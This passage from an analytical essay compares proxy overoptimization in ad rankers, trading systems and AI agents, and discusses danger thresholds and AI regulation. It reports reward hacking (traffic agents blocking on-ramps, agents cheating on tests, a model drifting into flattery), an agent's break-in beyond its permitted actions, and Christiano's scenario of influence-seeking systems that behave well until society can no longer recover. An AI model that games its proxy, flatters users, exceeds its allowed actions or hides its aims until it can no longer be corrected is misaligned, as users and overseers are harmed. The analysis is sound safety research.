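| Correlation under the base policy | Strictest cutoff with a guarantee of no loss | Selection, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Top 1 in 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | Top 1 in 26 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | Top 1 in 500 | 6.2 |
| 0.999 | Top 1 in 7,600 | 8.9 |

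Below a correlation of about 0.6, no cutoff comes with a guarantee. These figures are cautious because they allow for the worst possible pattern of errors. If the proxy and true reward were jointly normal, more selection would always help at any positive correlation. Still, the table shows that a safe limit depends strongly on the proxy. Using such a limit also requires knowing the true reward well enough to measure $r$, and a correlation of 0.999 would be very hard to confirm.

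An agent that acts over many steps raises another problem, because small changes in its actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues show that giving slightly less insulin than the base policy can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore measure divergence in the situations an agent reaches as well as in its actions. They also prove that almost no limit on divergence in actions alone can guarantee an improvement.

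The table gives their median true rewards from five runs, where higher is better. In the language-model task, each answer is a single action, so the two kinds of measurement are the same.

| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
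| Glucose control | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

Unlimited optimization did worse than the base policy in every task. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. In glucose control, KL divergence over situations and actions scored −48,900, almost as well as chi-squared, so most of the improvement came from including situations. In the language-model task, chi-squared's advantage was smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers chose the best strength for each limit by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally can't do.

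### Goals that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail by leaving out something people care about, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue. An invented example shows why this failure may come late. Suppose 100 units of land can go to farms or forests, people value both, and the proxy counts only farms. Initially, farms and forests cover 20 units each and the other 60 are idle. An optimizer that takes the idle land first makes people better off until farms cover 80 units, after which every new farm replaces forest.

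If the true value is the sum of the logarithms of the two areas, it rises from 6.0 to 7.4 by the time the idle land runs out. It returns to 6.0 when farms cover about 96 units, then falls without limit as the last forest disappears. This fall is closer to a catastrophe than anything in the heavy-tailed examples. But the turning point depends on how much land was idle, so the threshold is most naturally measured as the share of resources the optimizer controls. A system could apply many bits of selection to one field without coming near that threshold.

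Aouad and colleagues describe a related result by Karwowski and colleagues for agents that act over many steps. The agent's possible patterns of behaviour form a solid with flat faces. Optimization pushes the agent's behaviour towards the surface of this solid, and the best policies for the proxy and the true reward diverge when the behaviour reaches a face on which the two rewards disagree. How far optimization can go before that happens presumably depends on the shape of the solid and on both rewards, which again differ from one system to another.

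### From a failed proxy to a catastrophe

Overoptimizing a proxy is catastrophic only if the system can reach catastrophic outcomes. The same number of bits of optimization can be harmless in one setting and very damaging in another, as with the search for an encryption key.

One rule about catastrophe does apply to every system, because it makes no assumption about the proxy. If optimization makes no option more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, then it can't make a catastrophe more than $n$ times as likely either. Best-of-n sampling always meets this condition. If the base policy causes a catastrophe once in a trillion tasks, choosing the best of 1,000 options causes one at most once in a billion, even if the proxy actively favours catastrophes. The safe amount of optimization, in bits, is therefore at least

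$$\log_2\frac{\text{highest acceptable rate of catastrophe}}{\text{rate under the base policy}}$$

If the acceptable rate of catastrophe is one in a billion tasks, the threshold is 10 bits for a base policy that causes one catastrophe in a trillion tasks and 3.3 bits for a base policy that causes one in ten billion.

The same rule applies to an ad ranker, a trading system and a language-model agent, but the number differs because each has its own base policy. The rule covers only catastrophes that result from a single choice, not harm that builds up over many choices or comes from several systems reacting to one another. It also requires knowing the base policy's rate of catastrophe, and no practical test could measure a rate as low as one in a trillion.

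## How near to a danger threshold do the three systems come?

Nobody has calculated a danger threshold for a working ad ranker, trading system or language-model agent, so nobody can measure how close any of them is to one. One could instead judge by the record of ad rankers and trading systems, which have optimized crude proxies for years without a catastrophe. That record suggests that agents under comparable pressure will be safe too.

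### The argument from survival

Katja Grace makes a similar argument about corporations in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She takes a standard argument that AI will cause a catastrophe and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals such as revenue, these goals differ from what people want, and corporations have far more power than individuals. By the same reasoning, they would take control of the future from humanity. Grace accepts that corporations cause real problems, but people don't generally consider those problems a threat to human existence. Perhaps corporations are safer because they are made of humans, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough to pose such a threat. If so, she argues, people making the case for AI risk have to say which of these differences matters.

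Grace's argument is more modest than the argument from survival, and sounder. She disputes only the claim that a powerful system with an imperfect goal is bound to cause a catastrophe, so she doesn't need a measure of pressure. Ad rankers are a counterexample to a similar claim about proxies. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

She also gives two reasons why stronger optimization might remain harmless. People may adapt, so that much better ads soon meet much better resistance, and seizing power may not help achieve most goals. In one of her scenarios, superintelligent systems try to maximize Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. People buy a huge amount from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone is never the systems' best strategy. These reasons depend on how fast people adapt and which outcomes serve the goal, not on the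 amount of pressure.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to future systems. They expect organizations to test a system in less critical settings before letting it make consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

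This filter works only if people can see the failures. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the filter worked badly for social media feeds because it is extremely hard to attribute a social harm to a ranking algorithm. So despite rankers' long record, nobody has been able to confirm or rule out some of the harms they may have caused.

### How much the record can show

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence about rare events. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, 20 years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above 14%. If a new system then made no outcome of any choice more than twice as likely as before, which is at most one extra bit of optimization, the rate of catastrophe could double, and the upper limit on the annual chance would rise to 26%.

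The record would be more informative if proxies failed gradually, because people would see moderate failures before severe ones. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains why that might not happen. In the first half of his story, companies and governments use machine learning to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime. For a while people notice when a proxy goes wrong and correct it. As the systems become more complex, the corrections also require automated trial and error, which again optimizes for something easy to measure. Eventually profit comes mostly from manipulating consumers and regulators, and people may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

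The second half of Christiano's essay concerns systems that seek influence. They behave well while doing so gains them influence, and stop behaving well once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano warns that if people fix the small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. His danger threshold is therefore a level of dependence on automation, which a society could reach without any single system applying more bits of selection than before.

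We would expect a good record in the early years whether Christiano's story is right or there is no serious danger, so we can't use the record so far to choose between the two views. It would be more useful to know whether people are still correcting proxies as fast as optimization exploits them. The rise and fall of banned ads from China suggests that Meta can still correct its system when it chooses to, which is some evidence that advertising has not reached the later part of Christiano's story.

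Ad rankers may also be the wrong systems to look at. A summary of the discussion of Christiano's post, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, stresses that he was describing systems with broad abilities and goals of their own. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* makes a similar objection to Grace, arguing that the largest risks should come from the most powerful organizations, and that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation. Governments have fought world wars and built nuclear weapons, so their record is much less reassuring than that of corporations.

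### The premise that fails

The argument from survival works only if agents apply about as much pressure as ad rankers and trading systems do. Without a common scale, anyone can make this look true or false by choosing which figures to compare. The ranker's ceiling of 23.3 bits per impression is well above the 6.6 bits an agent needs to go from 1% to 100% success, which puts the agent within the range that people have survived. But the agent's 721 bits of KL divergence over a long task are 36,000 times the ranker's 0.02-bit effect on clicks.

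Neither pair of figures can show that agents are safe or that they are dangerous, because one pair compares a ceiling with a minimum and the other compares changes in text with changes in clicks. The second pair is therefore not evidence that a catastrophe is close.

Measures of the effort put into a system don't repair the premise of the argument from survival. Vendrov and Nixon call the optimization behind recommender systems one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world, because it involves thousands of engineers, the most advanced machine learning and a significant share of global computing power. In 2021 they added that the evidence of concrete harm from these systems was quite weak. Engineers and computers are inputs to the search, not a measure of how strongly it selects, so the two statements together support the argument less than they appear to.

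The argument also wrongly assumes that equal pressure means equal danger. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig had invented a method that found the exact optimum, so no search could have scored higher on his proxy. The result was harmless because he read the plans and didn't follow them. A system that ordered and served the food automatically could have done harm with the same search.

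*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ties danger to the kind of task a system can do. Its "hard" tasks have a huge number of possible action sequences, of which very few succeed. That condition alone nearly amounts to requiring many bits of selection, but the tasks must also be defined by an outcome that nobody knows how to reach and involve new and varied obstacles. The examples are on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Searching for an encryption key takes many bits but presents no new obstacles, so it doesn't qualify, and neither does choosing an ad or placing an order.

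The researchers did not think the AI systems of 2024 were dangerously capable. Agents have improved a lot since, but the 11-hour time horizon that METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol is still far short of a project that takes many people several years. If the researchers are right, agents are the only one of the three kinds of system moving towards their threshold. That would be a reason to worry more about agents, but one based on the tasks they can do rather than on a comparison of bits.

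### What would place each system

To judge how near a system is to a danger threshold, we would have to know how its proxy errs among the highest-scoring options, which outcomes the system can reach, and how much pressure it applies relative to a stated baseline. The table compares these requirements with what people have measured.

| System | What would have to be known | What people have measured |
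|---|---|---|
| Ad ranker | How often the highest-ranked ads are harmful | Meta's disputed internal estimates for scam ads, and outside audits of who sees which ads |
| Ad ranker | What years of its choices can do to people | Effects of feed ranking over about three months |
| Ad ranker | How far its choices differ from the baseline's | Gains in clicks and conversions over earlier rankers |
| Trading system | How far live results fall short of backtests, including rare large losses | Average shortfalls for hundreds of strategies, but little about the rarest losses |
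| Trading system | How far its trades can disrupt a market | Reconstructions of particular events, such as the 2010 Flash Crash |
| Trading system | How many independent strategies the search tried | Counts for some research systems, but seldom for commercial ones |
| Agent | How often its highest-scoring work is wrong or dishonest | Rates of detected cheating on tests |
| Agent | What it can do through its tools and network access | Results of evaluations, and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in |
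| Agent | Its divergence from its base model, and how many attempts it makes | Divergence in research models of up to 32 billion parameters |

Most recent progress has been on proxy errors in language models. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among high-scoring answers. When a proxy is inaccurate there, performance can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. A proxy's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much optimization pressure it can take before performance collapses.

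Knowing a proxy's largest error and the number of outputs sampled also isn't enough to tell whether a little selection will help or harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for the same five outputs. Both have a largest error of 0.9, and the base policy's average true reward is 0.31. One proxy overrates outputs that the base policy rarely produces, and best-of-n sampling with it raises the average true reward to about 0.68 before lowering it towards 0.10. The other overrates an output that is already common, and selection lowers the average true reward from the start.

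Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of proxy scores, which give only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors. They regard light-tailed scores as a strong sign of light-tailed errors, but not as proof. One of their tests, which scored random text, gave an ambiguous result. They also think future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

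*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of the proxy scores to decide how strongly to select among answers. It scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and estimates how many answers sit near the top, without needing anyone to judge the answers. But two proxies can produce the same set of scores even if one gives its highest scores to good answers and the other to bad ones, so the scores alone can't show how good the top answers are.

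*Whether or Where?* (2026) checks the top answers directly by comparing candidates' proxy ranks with their true values in a fixed pool, especially at the highest ranks. It then sets a limit on the number of draws and tests that limit on separate data. Rescaling the proxy doesn't change the result, so the method avoids the units problem that many other measures have. It is probably the closest thing to a practical way of placing a system relative to a danger threshold, but it needs reliable judgments of the outcomes, and the limit applies only to candidates like those in the pool.

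In principle, a platform could similarly audit its ad ranker by asking people, months later, whether they were glad they had responded to an ad. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes a slower test for recommender systems. Platforms would exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and allow independent audits. Such an experiment could reveal effects that build up over many choices, but it would miss changes that reach both groups, such as advertisers rewriting their ads to suit the new ranker.

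Trading firms can measure ordinary proxy errors better than the owners of ad rankers or language-model agents can, because they soon learn their live profit, which is close to their true objective. But profit doesn't measure harm to the market, and a few years of returns contain too few crises to show how bad the worst losses could be.

Of the three systems, an agent's reach is the hardest to establish, because its options include whatever it can do with code, while a ranker can only choose from the ads in its pool. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a list of an agent's permitted actions is not a reliable guide to what it can do.

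### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers need rules they can apply before anyone has made these measurements, and several have based their thresholds on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

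Training compute is a practical basis for a threshold because a developer can estimate it in advance, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But it treats operations used to predict ordinary text the same as those used to raise a flawed reward, and it excludes search done when the model is used. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations stays below the European threshold even if someone uses it to pick the best of a million answers, which adds about 20 bits of selection.

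An ad ranker could exceed the European figure of 10^25 operations. At the rate estimated earlier, training for GEM, Meta's central ads model, would reach it in about 67 days. The presumption still wouldn't apply, because the Act limits it to models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. California's law also covers only models designed for general use.

Trading systems escape for the same reason, and simple ones such as the selling algorithm in the Flash Crash use very little compute anyway.

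Other laws cover rankers and trading systems, but they don't measure optimization pressure either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including those from their recommender and advertising systems. US brokers with direct access to a market must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, a rule the SEC enforced against Knight Capital. The number of users indicates how far a ranker's effects can spread, and a capital limit restricts the losses a trading system can cause. These rules address the outcomes a system can bring about, which is one of the facts needed to place it on the scale.

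### Capability thresholds

AI companies also set thresholds for their models' capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has levels called High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

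The designation describes what Astra can do when given a task, not how strongly it pursues a proxy or how far training moved it from its base model. Suppose two models can carry out the same attacks, but one attacks only on request and the other attacks whenever that would raise its score. Both would meet the definition of Critical, although the second is plainly more dangerous to leave running unattended.

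Even so, capability is closer than a count of bits to what catastrophe requires in theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe requires extraordinary competence. In the paper's electricity-grid example, an agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

The 2025 version of the framework tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI applies it to its own models, and it isn't designed to catch an ad ranker or a trading system. A ranker that slowly changed the tastes of a billion people would have none of these capabilities, and neither would a group of trading programs that learned to collude. Even for a language model, a capability threshold can miss a change in the proxy it is trained on, such as the one that made GPT-4o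 flatter its users.
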